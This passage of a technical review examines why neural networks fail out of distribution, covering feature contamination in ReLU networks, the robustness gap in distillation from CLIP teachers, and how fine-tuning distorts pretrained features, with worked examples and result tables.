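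$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\epsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\epsilon_W=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the limit is 60% for 100 examples and 99% for 10,000. More data can therefore help if the processes differ slightly inside the window. If they agree there exactly, as $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ do, the limit stays at 50% for any number of examples, and cross-validation or a lower training loss cannot improve on it. Examples from just outside the window can, if the two processes differ there.

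A correct assumption about the target function can make predictions accurate where the training data alone do not determine the answer. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with tanh units on $\sin x$ for inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The average error, relative to the average size of the target, was 0.3% in this range and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. When they gave an identical network the inputs $(\sin x,\cos x)$ instead of $x$, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. This is expected because one of the new inputs is the target itself, and the test points repeat input values from training. If the target had been the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine, which stays within about 1% of the sine in the training range, this second network would have had an error of 99.8% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$.

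Pretraining can supply an assumption too. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9%. When given data from the polynomial, it also continued them as a sine.

A neural network can extrapolate poorly even when its inputs are well suited to the task. Aguilar and colleagues tried to extrapolate $x^2$ up to 10 from noisy data between 1 and 2. They took logarithms of both input and output, which turns the target into a straight line. On the transformed data, linear regression had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network had an error of 83.3%. The test inputs still lay outside the training range after the transformation, and the network did not continue the line.

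For $x_1x_2$, knowing that the target is symmetric in its two bits would give the label at $(-1,1)$, which must equal the label of $-1$ seen in training at $(1,-1)$. Symmetry does not determine the label at $(-1,-1)$, where the lowest-degree symmetric fit, $x_1+x_2-1$, outputs $-3$ instead of 1. Abbe and colleagues tested this case by withholding only inputs on which both bits are $-1$, and the transformer learned a function very close to $x_1+x_2-1$.

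## Background features that have nothing to do with the label

Unlike shortcuts, which do harm because they predict the label in training, background features don't predict the label, and a linear model trained on enough such data ignores them. Zhang and colleagues proved that ReLU networks are subject to an effect called feature contamination, in which SGD makes the hidden units that detect core features respond to background features too, so the network's loss rises when the background changes.

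### A task that the core features solve

Their data model represents every feature as a direction in input space. Let $m_1,\dots,m_{d_0}$ be orthogonal vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, some of them core features and the rest background features. To generate a training example, draw a label $y=\pm1$ with equal probability, draw an independent strength $z_j$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, and set

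$$x=y\sum_{j\in\text{core}}z_jm_j+\sum_{j\in\text{bg}}z_jm_j .$$

The label flips the sign of all core features and does not affect the background features. At test time, the core strengths have the same distribution as in training, but the background strengths lie between $-1$ and 0.

With one feature of each kind and a mean strength of 0.5, the two classes are centred on $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ in training, and on $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$ at test time. The sign of the first coordinate gives the label in both cases.

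This design rules out several other explanations for failure. The background is independent of the label, so it is not a shortcut. The core features determine the label without error, unlike the noisy core feature in the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues. Because the features are orthogonal, a linear map could separate core features from background features before training starts.

The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and no bias terms:

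$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^m a_k\max(0,\langle w_k,x\rangle).$$

Each output weight $a_k$ is set randomly to $1/m$ or $-1/m$ and stays fixed, while SGD trains the hidden weights $w_k$ from small random values. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,h(x))$, which is zero when $y\,h(x) \ge 1$. Training also includes weak weight decay.

Every training step uses a fresh, large batch of examples, so the network has no fixed training set to memorize. Feature contamination would therefore not decrease with more data of the same kind, unlike the memorization of backgrounds that Bombari and Mondelli studied.

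### Neurons that fire for one class

A ReLU unit fires when its pre-activation $\langle w_k,x\rangle$ is positive, and it learns only from examples on which it fires. With learning rate $\eta$ and leaving out weight decay, the average update is

$$\Delta w_k=\eta\,a_k\,\mathbb E\big[\,y\,x\,\mathbf 1\{\langle w_k,x\rangle>0\}\,\mathbf 1\{y\,h(x)<1\}\,\big],$$

where each $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

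When a neuron has a positive output weight, examples with $y=1$ move its weights towards themselves, and examples with $y=-1$ move them away. Its average pre-activation therefore rises for $y=1$ and falls for $y=-1$. As the neuron fires less often for $y=-1$, those examples lose their influence on it. A neuron with a negative output weight does the opposite and ends up firing for $y=-1$.

The proof follows the constant fraction of neurons whose random initial weights give them a sufficiently positive average pre-activation on the class that matches their output weight. Since the pre-activation is a sum of many independent terms, its distribution is close to Gaussian, and the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the difference, converts its mean into a firing rate. Zhang and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that after about $m/(\eta\sqrt d)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, a constant fraction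 of neurons fires for its own class with probability $1-O(1/\sqrt{d_0})$ and for the other class with a probability that tends to zero as $d_0$ grows.

The core and background weights take longer to reach their full size, about $m/(\eta d_0)$ steps. The proof requires the firing pattern to settle first, so it assumes that $d$ is at least of order $d_0^{2.01}$. At the lower end of that range, the ratio of settling time to growth time is $d_0^{-0.005}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 0.97 when $d_0=1{,}000$. With $d=d_0^3$, it would be about 0.03. The two stages may therefore overlap in networks of realistic size, although the mechanism only requires the firing rates to differ between classes.

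### Why the background no longer cancels

Suppose a neuron with a positive output weight fires on a fraction $p$ of the examples with $y=1$ and a fraction $q$ of those with $y=-1$. Let every strength have mean $\mu$, and treat firing as independent of any single strength, which is a reasonable approximation when there are many features. While all examples still have a positive loss, the average updates, apart from the factor $\eta/m$, are

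$$\text{core: }\tfrac12(p+q)\,\mu,\qquad \text{background: }\tfrac12(p-q)\,\mu .$$

If a unit fires on a fraction $p=0.9$ of examples with $y=1$ and $q=0.1$ of examples with $y=-1$, and the mean strength is 0.5, the first group adds $0.5\times0.9\times0.5=0.225$ to the background weight and the second subtracts $0.5\times0.1\times0.5=0.025$. The net update is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for a core weight. A linear unit responds to every example, so $p=q=1$ and its background update is zero.

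Neurons that detect the other class receive the same background update of 0.2, because both their output weight and their firing pattern are reversed. Background weights therefore increase in both groups of neurons, while core weights grow in opposite directions.

Theorem 4.2 makes this precise. With $\mu_j$ the mean of $z_j$ in training, after a number of steps of order $m/(\eta d_0)$ a constant fraction of neurons satisfies

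$$\sum_{j\in\text{core}}\mu_j\langle w_k,m_j\rangle=y\cdot\Theta(1),\qquad \sum_{j\in\text{bg}}\mu_j\langle w_k,m_j\rangle=\widetilde\Theta(1),$$

where $y$ is the class the neuron detects. The symbol $\Theta(1)$ means that a quantity stays between two positive constants as the problem grows, and the tilde allows logarithmic factors as well. These sums are the average contributions of core and background features to the pre-activation, apart from the sign of the label.

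The background weights also lower the training loss. On a training example, the neurons that fire are mostly those for the correct class, and the positive background strengths increase their activation. The background therefore raises the correct class's score on examples from both classes, even though it gives no information about which class is correct. It works like a bias term that takes effect only after the core features have selected a group of neurons.

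Weight decay doesn't prevent neurons from learning background features. Suppose a neuron needs an average pre-activation of 1 on its own class and every feature has a mean strength of 0.5. Using 32 core features alone requires a squared weight norm of at least $4/32=0.125$. Adding 32 background features reduces this minimum to $4/64=0.0625$, so an L2 penalty would favour the neuron that uses both. In the theorem, the penalty's strength is at most of order $d_0/m^{1.01}$, so its effect on the weights is small compared with the growth from the hinge loss.

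The effect depends on the background having a nonzero mean. Because the two classes are equally common, core features cancel in the average training input, so subtracting that average from every input removes exactly the background mean. If the background strengths are symmetric around their mean, as uniform ones are, the two classes then become mirror images, and the average background update is zero for any hidden weights as long as all examples still have a positive loss. Centring the inputs, a common step in preparing data, would therefore remove this cause of contamination in the model. Real classes are rarely mirror images, so centring may not prevent it in a real network.

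### What a background shift does to the score

If a neuron's core features contribute 1.0 to its pre-activation on its own class and its background features contribute 0.6, the pre-activation falls from 1.6 to 0.4 when the background reverses.

To see the effect on the classifier, pair this neuron with one for the other class, whose core contribution on the same example is $-1.0$ and whose background contribution is also 0.6. Write $B$ for the background contribution. The score of the correct class is the activation of the first neuron minus that of the second:

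$$\max(0,\,1+B)-\max(0,\,B-1).$$

| Background | $B$ | Neuron for the correct class | Neuron for the other class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Twice as strong | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Absent | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reversed | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reversed and twice as strong | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, the score would be $(1+B)-(B-1)=2$ in every row, so even if linear units had background weights like these, the two background contributions would cancel in the output. The non-linearity therefore matters both for learning the background and for letting it affect the prediction.

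The direction of the shift also matters. A stronger background of the same sign does no harm here, but Zhang and colleagues chose a shift that makes every background strength negative. These values lie outside the training range, so the task partly requires extrapolation. A shift within that range could at most remove the background, which would lower the score in the example from 1.6 to 1.0.

Theorem 4.3 states that after a number of steps of order $m/(\eta d_0)$, up to logarithmic factors, the expected training loss tends to zero while the OOD risk is $\widetilde\Theta(1)$. Its proof shows that the reversal lowers the correct score by $\widetilde\Theta(1)$ and derives the rise in loss from this drop. That step depends on the training scores not being far above 1, which is plausible with hinge loss because an example contributes no gradient once its score passes 1.

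This risk is measured in hinge loss and doesn't translate directly into an error rate. If we rescale the example so that the training score is 1, the reversal lowers the score to 0.25 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.75, but the prediction is still correct. In the last row of the table, both neurons are off, so the output is zero and the hinge loss is 1. In a larger network, any remaining neurons would then determine the class. The paired neurons don't push the output toward the wrong class in any row.

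The theorem also assumes fewer background features than core features, by a factor of order $\log d_0$. As the problem grows, the core contribution should therefore outweigh the background contribution, and a reversal would lower the scores but leave most predictions unchanged. A reversal would do more damage if there were equal numbers of core and background features. If all the weights in a neuron also had the same size, its average pre-activation on its own class would fall to zero, and it would fire for only about half of those test examples.

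### Linear networks and fixed kernels

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced every ReLU with the identity function and kept the rest of the set-up. Theorem 4.4 states that, with high probability, every background weight in this linear network satisfies

$$|\langle w_k,m_j\rangle|\le\widetilde O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt d}\right),$$

which is about the size of the random initial weights. Background updates from the two classes cancel, so training adds almost nothing to them.

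The cancellation depends on the classes being of equal size. If 70% of the examples had $y=1$, a linear unit with a positive output weight would receive a background update of $0.7\times0.5-0.3\times0.5=0.2$ at the start of training, the same as the ReLU unit with firing rates of 0.9 and 0.1. So a linear network without bias terms can also pick up a background feature if the classes are unbalanced and the background has a nonzero mean.

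The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks in the lazy regime, where each random hidden unit fires at different rates for the two classes before training. This suggests that a fixed kernel could show the same effect, and a calculation with two training examples confirms this.

Let the first coordinate be the core feature and the second the background. The training examples are $(1,\,0.77)$ with label 1 and $(-1,\,0.77)$ with label $-1$, where 0.77 is the square root of 0.6, and the test example is $(1,-0.77)$. For an infinitely wide ReLU network in which only the hidden layer trains, the NTK is, up to scale,

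$$K(x,x')=\langle x,x'\rangle\,\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs in radians.

| Model | Output at $(1,\,0.77)$ | Output at $(1,-0.77)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolator with the smallest L2 norm | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel regression with the fixed NTK | 1 | 0.13 |
| Two ReLU neurons with the smallest hidden weights | 1 | 0.25 |

The last row assumes a network with one neuron for each class and fixed output weights of equal size and opposite sign. The network's output falls by the same factor as in the previous example, from 1.6 to 0.4. The fixed kernel's output falls by an even larger factor, although the kernel learns no features.

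The two examples show that a label-independent background can affect a classifier without feature learning, though they don't establish how a kernel model would behave on the full data model. Zhang and colleagues group linear models and NTKs together when they criticize earlier theory, but the two should be treated separately for this effect. Their proof establishes a difference between ReLU networks and linear networks, and a fixed ReLU kernel can show the same effect as the ReLU network.

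### Simulations with other activations and optimizers

Zhang and colleagues simulated the task with 32 core features, 32 background features, 256 input dimensions and 256 hidden units. For training, they drew the strengths uniformly from 0 to 1 and used SGD with batches of 1,000. The ReLU network's training loss quickly approached zero, but its loss on reversed backgrounds stayed high. Its firing rates for the two classes moved apart, and its weights on both kinds of feature grew. The linear network did not accumulate background weights, and its loss was low both in training and on reversed backgrounds.

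These simulations lie outside the theorem's assumptions. For 64 features, $d_0^{2.01}$ is about 4,300, far more than 256, and there are as many background features as core features. So the effect doesn't require the high dimension used in the proof, but the equal numbers also make the background more influential than the theorem allows.

In a second task, the network had to output the strengths of all the core features instead of a class. A ReLU network again learned the background and had a low training loss but a high loss under the shift. A linear network again did not learn the background, but it cannot represent this target, because each target $z_j$ is the absolute value of the core input $yz_j$.

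A third set of experiments relaxed several assumptions. The core features of the two classes lay in hyperballs with radii of 1 and 2, so no linear rule could separate them. Both layers had trainable weights and biases, and the optimizer was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Networks with ReLU, GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), sigmoid and tanh activations all learned the background features and had a high loss when those features shifted.

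The earlier calculation suggests why the effect extends to other activations. The slope of a smooth unit varies with its pre-activation, even though the unit doesn't switch on and off. If the average slope differs between classes, the background updates need not cancel. These experiments also show that the effect doesn't require a fixed output layer or the absence of bias terms. Because they changed several things at once, we can't tell how much each change affects the size of the effect.

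### Evidence from image networks

In image networks, nobody knows the true core and background directions, so the evidence is less direct. Zhang and colleagues first checked whether hidden units respond mainly to a few classes, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) that they had trained to copy the representations of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. After training, a typical unit activated often for a few classes and rarely for most others. But in the later blocks of the ResNet and all blocks of the transformer, the random initial network already had this asymmetry, so training did not create it there.

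They also measured selectivity, which compares a unit's mean activation on its strongest class with its average over all classes. Selectivity is the difference between these two numbers divided by the sum of their absolute values. It was higher in trained networks than in random ones, and it fell on OOD images. They attribute the fall to background shifts that reduce activation.

This explanation doesn't fit the simple mechanism well. Selectivity is a ratio, so it stays the same when all activations shrink by the same factor. In the two-class example, a neuron with mean activations of 1.6 and 0 has a selectivity of 1/3, and it still does after the reversal, when the means are 0.4 and 0. The fall in selectivity in the image networks therefore needs some further cause, such as a change in how the units respond to the objects themselves.

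Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make heatmaps of the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. When they changed the style of training images while trying to keep the objects intact, the objects received less weight in the copied ResNet's heatmaps. We would expect this from feature contamination, but style transfer can also alter texture and outlines, which may be core features for an image network.

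The closest test of a label-independent background used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues padded the training images with brick-red pixels regardless of class, then resized them to their original dimensions. They adversarially trained one ResNet-32 on these images and another on the originals, and visualized the features in the 31st layer of each. The first network's features clearly differed in colour from the second's and had visible red areas, so the first network had learned something about the padding.

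The red areas had no obvious geometric pattern, which the paper attributes to random cropping and flipping during training. The purely visual comparison shows that a deep network can represent an irrelevant background, but it doesn't measure how accuracy changes when the padding changes colour. A stronger test would vary the padding at test time and compare the drop in accuracy with the strength of the learned background features.

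### Restricting the updates to a subspace

Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting SGD updates to the subspace spanned by the core features, where no background weight can grow. In the numerical example, this would remove the background update of 0.2 and keep the core update of 0.25. They leave open how to find the subspace when nobody has labelled the features as core or background.

In this data model, the average training input is $\sum_{j\in\text{bg}}\mu_jm_j$, and when a neuron's firing is independent of individual feature strengths, the background weights grow along exactly this direction. Removing this direction from every update would prevent most of the contamination without any knowledge of the separate features. This works only because the core features cancel in the average. In photographs, the average image also contains parts of the objects, and a change of background need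 not correspond to a fixed direction in pixel space.

Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) identified a different failure in *Don't forget the nullspace!*, in which test data from a new domain lie in the nullspace of the learned features, meaning the directions those features don't respond to. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that projecting a network's intermediate representations onto certain subspaces may improve OOD performance. However, projecting representations changes what later layers receive, while restricting updates limits what the weights can learn, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

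Deliberately changing the background can help reveal background directions. *Environment-Invariant Subspace Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) pairs each face image with a copy that has a perturbed environment. It uses these pairs to learn a low-rank projection of CLIP features that is meant to keep signs of forgery and discard environmental variation, and the detector uses only the projected features. Such pairs can reveal only the kinds of variation the perturbations imitate. If a perturbation also damages the signs of forgery, the projection may remove useful information.

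Some existing methods restrict the training updates themselves, but for other purposes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses gradient projection to limit the loss of language models' general abilities during safety training. It estimates a subspace from gradients on small reference datasets, removes nearly redundant directions, and re-estimates the subspace periodically because the gradients change during training. The same procedure could estimate background directions if the reference data varied the background and kept the core features fixed. This estimate would also need to be refreshed, since a deep network's hidden features change during training.

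*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) studies "subspace juntas", predictors that depend on the input only through a low-dimensional subspace. Their good performance can carry over from training to test inputs if the two have the same or nearly the same distribution after projection onto that subspace. The core subspace in the contamination model meets this condition. But the argument also requires the learned predictor to depend only on directions within the subspace, and a contaminated ReLU network also depends on directions outside it.

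Linear theory can be misleading about when shrinking an environment feature is useful. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) analyses a method that does this before fitting a ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty). There, shrinking helps only if the environment feature correlates with the label in training and the regression has finite regularization. An unregularized regression can undo the shrinking with a larger weight. If the feature is uncorrelated with the label, its weight is already zero, so shrinking has no effect. But a ReLU network in the contamination model has positive background weights even though the correlation is zero, so shrinking the background features could reduce its loss under a shift.

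## Copying and fine-tuning pre-trained representations

Feature contamination arises while a network learns its features from labels. Engineers often start instead with a network that already has good features because it was pre-trained on a large and varied dataset. They can train a new network to copy those features, or fine-tune the original network by continuing to train it on a new task. Either way, training can lose some of the original features' robustness.

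### Training a student to match a robust teacher

Zhang and colleagues tested copying through distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Each student had its teacher's architecture but random initial weights. A network's representation of an image is the list of numbers it computes just before its final classifier. The researchers trained each student to minimize the distance between its representation of each training image and its teacher's.

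Five of the six teachers were versions of CLIP, four of them ResNets of different sizes and one a vision transformer. The sixth was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned. Five of the eight test datasets are alternatives to ImageNet's test set, including drawings, sketches and photographs from unusual viewpoints. The other three are Camelyon17 (tissue slides from several hospitals), iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras) and DomainNet, where the students were trained on clip art, paintings and photographs and tested on sketches.

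To evaluate a representation, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the ID training set. They then measured effective robustness, which is how much OOD performance exceeds that of standard models with the same ID performance. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent, except for iWildCam, which uses the macro F1 score. The OOD figures for ImageNet are averages over the five alternative test sets.

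| Data and teacher | Teacher, ID | Student, ID | Teacher, OOD | Student, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-101 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50x4 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| Camelyon17, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
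| DomainNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |
| iWildCam, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |

The students were more robust than standard models, but on the ImageNet test sets they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the teachers. They did even worse on iWildCam and DomainNet. The students fell furthest behind their teachers on images that looked least like the training photographs. The ResNet-50 student came within 1.1 points of its teacher on ImageNetV2, a new test set that closely imitates the original, but fell 13 points behind on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects.

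### Other explanations for the gap

Zhang and colleagues argue that any shortcuts the student inherits from its teacher should harm both networks about equally, so they can't explain the difference between them. But a student can also find its own shortcuts. Suppose one number in the teacher's representation measures how camel-like an animal's shape is. If most camels in the training photographs stand on sand, the student can partly predict that number from the sand, even though the teacher ignores the sand.

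Memorized test images probably don't explain most of the robustness advantage that CLIP, the teacher, has over the student. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that removed images similar to the OOD test sets before pre-training and found that CLIP kept a large part of its robustness. But CLIP saw far more varied images than the student did. The student was never trained on the teacher's outputs for sketches, so it had to extrapolate from photographs, and many functions that match the teacher on photographs differ from it on sketches. Training another student on the teacher's outputs for unlabelled sketches would show how much of the gap comes from the lack of training on sketches.

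Imperfect copying is harder to rule out on some datasets. Zhang and colleagues argue that distillation succeeded, on the grounds that the students matched their teachers' ID performance. That is true for the four ResNets on ImageNet and for Camelyon17, where the differences are below 0.6 points. But the vision transformer's student was 5.8 points behind on ImageNet, even though it was also trained to match the teacher's intermediate representations. The student was 9.1 points behind on DomainNet and 17 points behind on iWildCam. Even equal accuracy doesn't prove that two representations are the same, because a probe for ImageNet's classes uses only the directions that help separate those classes.

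The experiment is good evidence that a good training target isn't enough for out-of-distribution generalization, at least for the ResNets. It doesn't show that feature contamination is the cause, because ordinary shortcuts in the student's own images or poor extrapolation could produce the same gap.

### Selective units and linearly separable styles

Neuron selectivity, the earlier measure of how strongly a unit favours one class, provides similarly limited evidence. With 1,000 classes, a ReLU unit scores 0 if it responds equally to all of them and 0.998 if it responds to only one. The students scored higher than random networks and lost selectivity on OOD images, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare them with the teachers, so these measurements can't explain why the teachers were more robust.

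A separate measurement compared teacher and student activations in the first residual block of the ResNet-50. The teacher's activations were considerably denser, even on ImageNet images, where the two networks had nearly the same accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reason that an image with many features activates many units if each feature has its own units, and fewer if features share units. The result fits their theory, but the two networks had different training data and objectives, either of which could also change how many units are active.

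They also conjecture that diverse pre-training makes irrelevant features linear in the representation rather than removing them, and that this reduces contamination. To see why this might help, let $c=\pm1$ be the class and let $b$ measure the style of the image, with $b=0$ in training and $b=1$ at test time. If the representation is $(c,\,b)$, the smallest-norm linear classifier that fits the training data has weights $(1,0)$, and the new style doesn't affect its score. If the representation is $(c(1-0.6b),\,b)$, the same classifier's score for an image with $c=1$ falls from 1 to 0.4 when the style changes.

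Zhang and colleagues tested the conjecture on PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of objects in seven categories. They trained classifiers on the first three styles and tested them on sketches. They also trained linear classifiers to predict an image's style from each representation.

| Representation | ID accuracy | Accuracy on sketches | Error in predicting style |
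|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 91.6% | 0.06% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 85.7% | 0.19% |
| ResNet-50 trained on PACS | 99.3% | 76.5% | 1.02% |

The low style error shows that CLIP keeps information about style, which supports the claim that pre-training doesn't remove irrelevant features. The evidence that pre-training separates these features from the class is weaker, because a linear classifier can identify the style 99% of the time even from the representations of the network trained on PACS. In the example with $(c(1-0.6b),\,b)$, a linear classifier could identify the style perfectly from the second coordinate even though style also changes the first. A more direct test would redraw the same objects in another style and check whether every representation shifts by the same amount in the same direction.

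### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Engineers can avoid copying by starting from the pre-trained weights and either training a linear probe or fine-tuning every layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that full fine-tuning can do better than a linear probe in distribution but worse out of distribution.

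Their theory uses a network $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where the matrix $B$ computes the features and the vector $v$, called the head, combines them. The network is linear in its inputs but not in its weights, because $v$ multiplies $B$. With squared loss, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L=2\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,v\,x_i^\top .$$

Fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that the new data cover, because $(\nabla_BL)\,u=0$ for any direction $u$ orthogonal to every fine-tuning input. The head adapts to these changed features, but it also applies to the features $Bu$, which stay the same.

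Suppose the true function is $x_1+x_2$ and pre-training has found the perfect feature direction, $B_0=(0.71,\,0.71)$. The only training example is $(1,0)$ with label 1. Linear probing sets the head $v$ to 1.41, which gives the correct function everywhere. Fine-tuning with the head initialized at zero changes both the head and the first feature weight. In the limit of small steps, $v^2-\|B\|^2$ stays constant, so training ends at $B=(1.13,\,0.71)$ and $v=0.88$. The network fits the training example, but at $(0,1)$ it outputs 0.62 instead of 1. If the head starts at 3 instead, the output at $(0,1)$ is 2.08.

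Kernel regression with the NTK at the pre-trained weights gives the same function as linear probing, which outputs 1 at $(0,1)$. While the head is zero, small changes to $B$ have no effect on the output, so the linearized network can adjust only the head. Even in this simple network, the kernel misses the distortion because the features change during training.

Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning. For perfect pre-trained features and test inputs with uncorrelated coordinates of unit mean square, it becomes

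$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}}\ \ge\ \frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2},\qquad \varphi^2=\bigl|(v_0^\top v_*)^2-(v_*^\top v_*)^2\bigr| .$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $v_0$ is the initial head, $v_*$ is the correct head, and $w_*$ contains the true function's weights on the inputs. The angle $\theta$ is the largest principal angle between the directions the features use and the directions missing from the training data. For the example with a zero head, the bound is 0.24 and the final error is 0.38.

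In the proof, the features stay fixed in the missing directions, so the head would have to move close to $v_*$ to give correct predictions there. But the head and the features change together, so a large change in the head also changes the features in the covered directions and causes errors there. This holds at every moment of training, so early stopping doesn't remove the problem. If the pre-trained features are imperfect, fine-tuning has an advantage in distribution because it can adapt them, while a probe may be unable to fit the data.

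The analysis also suggests fixing this by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from that head. In the example, the probe already fits the data, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features, the head starts closer to a good solution, so the features should need to change less.

### Results on image datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten distribution shifts, using ResNet-50 networks for most datasets and a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet. The figures below date from 2022.

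| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | DomainNet, OOD | CIFAR-10.1, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Linear probing had higher OOD accuracy than fine-tuning on all but two of the ten datasets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the original data. Fine-tuning could also do better out of distribution when the pre-trained features were poor. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD test accuracy to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing.

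Measurements of the features only partly agree with the theory. On Living-17, an animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features therefore moved 89% as far as the ID features, whereas in the linear model, features in directions missing from the training data don't move. In a deep network, changing the weights for one image usually changes the features of others too. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning moved the features much less after initial probing, by only 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images.

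### How pre-training changes the bias of fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues take the pre-trained features as given. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses both pre-training and fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own hidden weights.

After pre-training, they reset the output weights to a value $\gamma$ and adjust the network so that its output starts at zero, while the hidden weights keep a record of pre-training. Let $\hat\beta_j$ be the weight that the pre-trained function gives to input $j$. Let $c$ measure the overall size of the initial weights before pre-training, and let $\lambda$, between $-1$ and 1, compare the two layers, with negative values meaning that the hidden layer started smaller. If fine-tuning reaches zero error, it finds the interpolator that minimizes the penalty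 of Woodworth and colleagues, except that each input now has its own scale. Their $\alpha^2$ becomes $s_j/4$, where

$$s_j=2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta_j/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2 .$$

A larger $s_j$ lowers the penalty for using input $j$. When $c$ is small, $s_j$ is close to $2(1+\lambda)|\hat\beta_j|+\gamma^2$, so fine-tuning relies more on the inputs that mattered in pre-training. All the scales are nearly equal when $c$ is large, so pre-training then has little effect.

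The earlier two-input data, with $x_2=2x_1$ and $y=x_1$, show how much the choice can matter. If the pre-trained function was exactly $x_1$ and $\gamma=0$, the formula gives the following results after fine-tuning.

| Initial weights before pre-training | Final weights | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, equal layers ($c=0.01$, $\lambda=0$) | (0.90, 0.05) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
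| Small, with a much smaller hidden layer ($c=0.01$, $\lambda=-0.99$) | (0.30, 0.35) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Large, equal layers ($c=10$, $\lambda=0$) | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

All three networks began fine-tuning with the same output, and all three fit the fine-tuning data. The first network is nearly right at both test points if $x_1$ determines the label, but it is the worst of the three if $x_2$ does, because pre-training biased it toward $x_1$.

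Anguita and colleagues find that a smaller initial hidden layer lets a network reuse pre-trained features and still learn which of them the new task needs. This works best when the new task depends on a subset of the features used in pre-training. In their experiments, the same initialization settings also affected how well ResNets generalized on images and transformers on modular arithmetic. Their error formula measures the distance between the learned and true weights. In the diagonal model, a small distance also limits the error on shifted inputs of moderate size.

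### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

A linear probe is linear in its weights, so the earlier results on minimum norms, maximum margins and reweighting apply to it directly, with the frozen representation as the input. These results can predict how the probe will use the representation, but they don't explain how pre-training produced it.

Showing that a kernel account applies to fine-tuning all the weights requires more evidence. The account can work if the weights stay close enough to their pre-trained values for the linear approximation to hold. The kernel then comes from the pre-trained network and includes features that a random network's kernel would lack. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that language models fine-tune in a nearly linear regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to encourage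 near-linear fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, but notes that fine-tuning isn't always linear.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) took the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP models and applied them to the linear approximation around the pre-trained weights. The approximation performed worse than the fine-tuned network, so the non-linear effects of those changes contributed to performance. It is therefore unsafe to assume by default that a fixed kernel describes full fine-tuning of image models.

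### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

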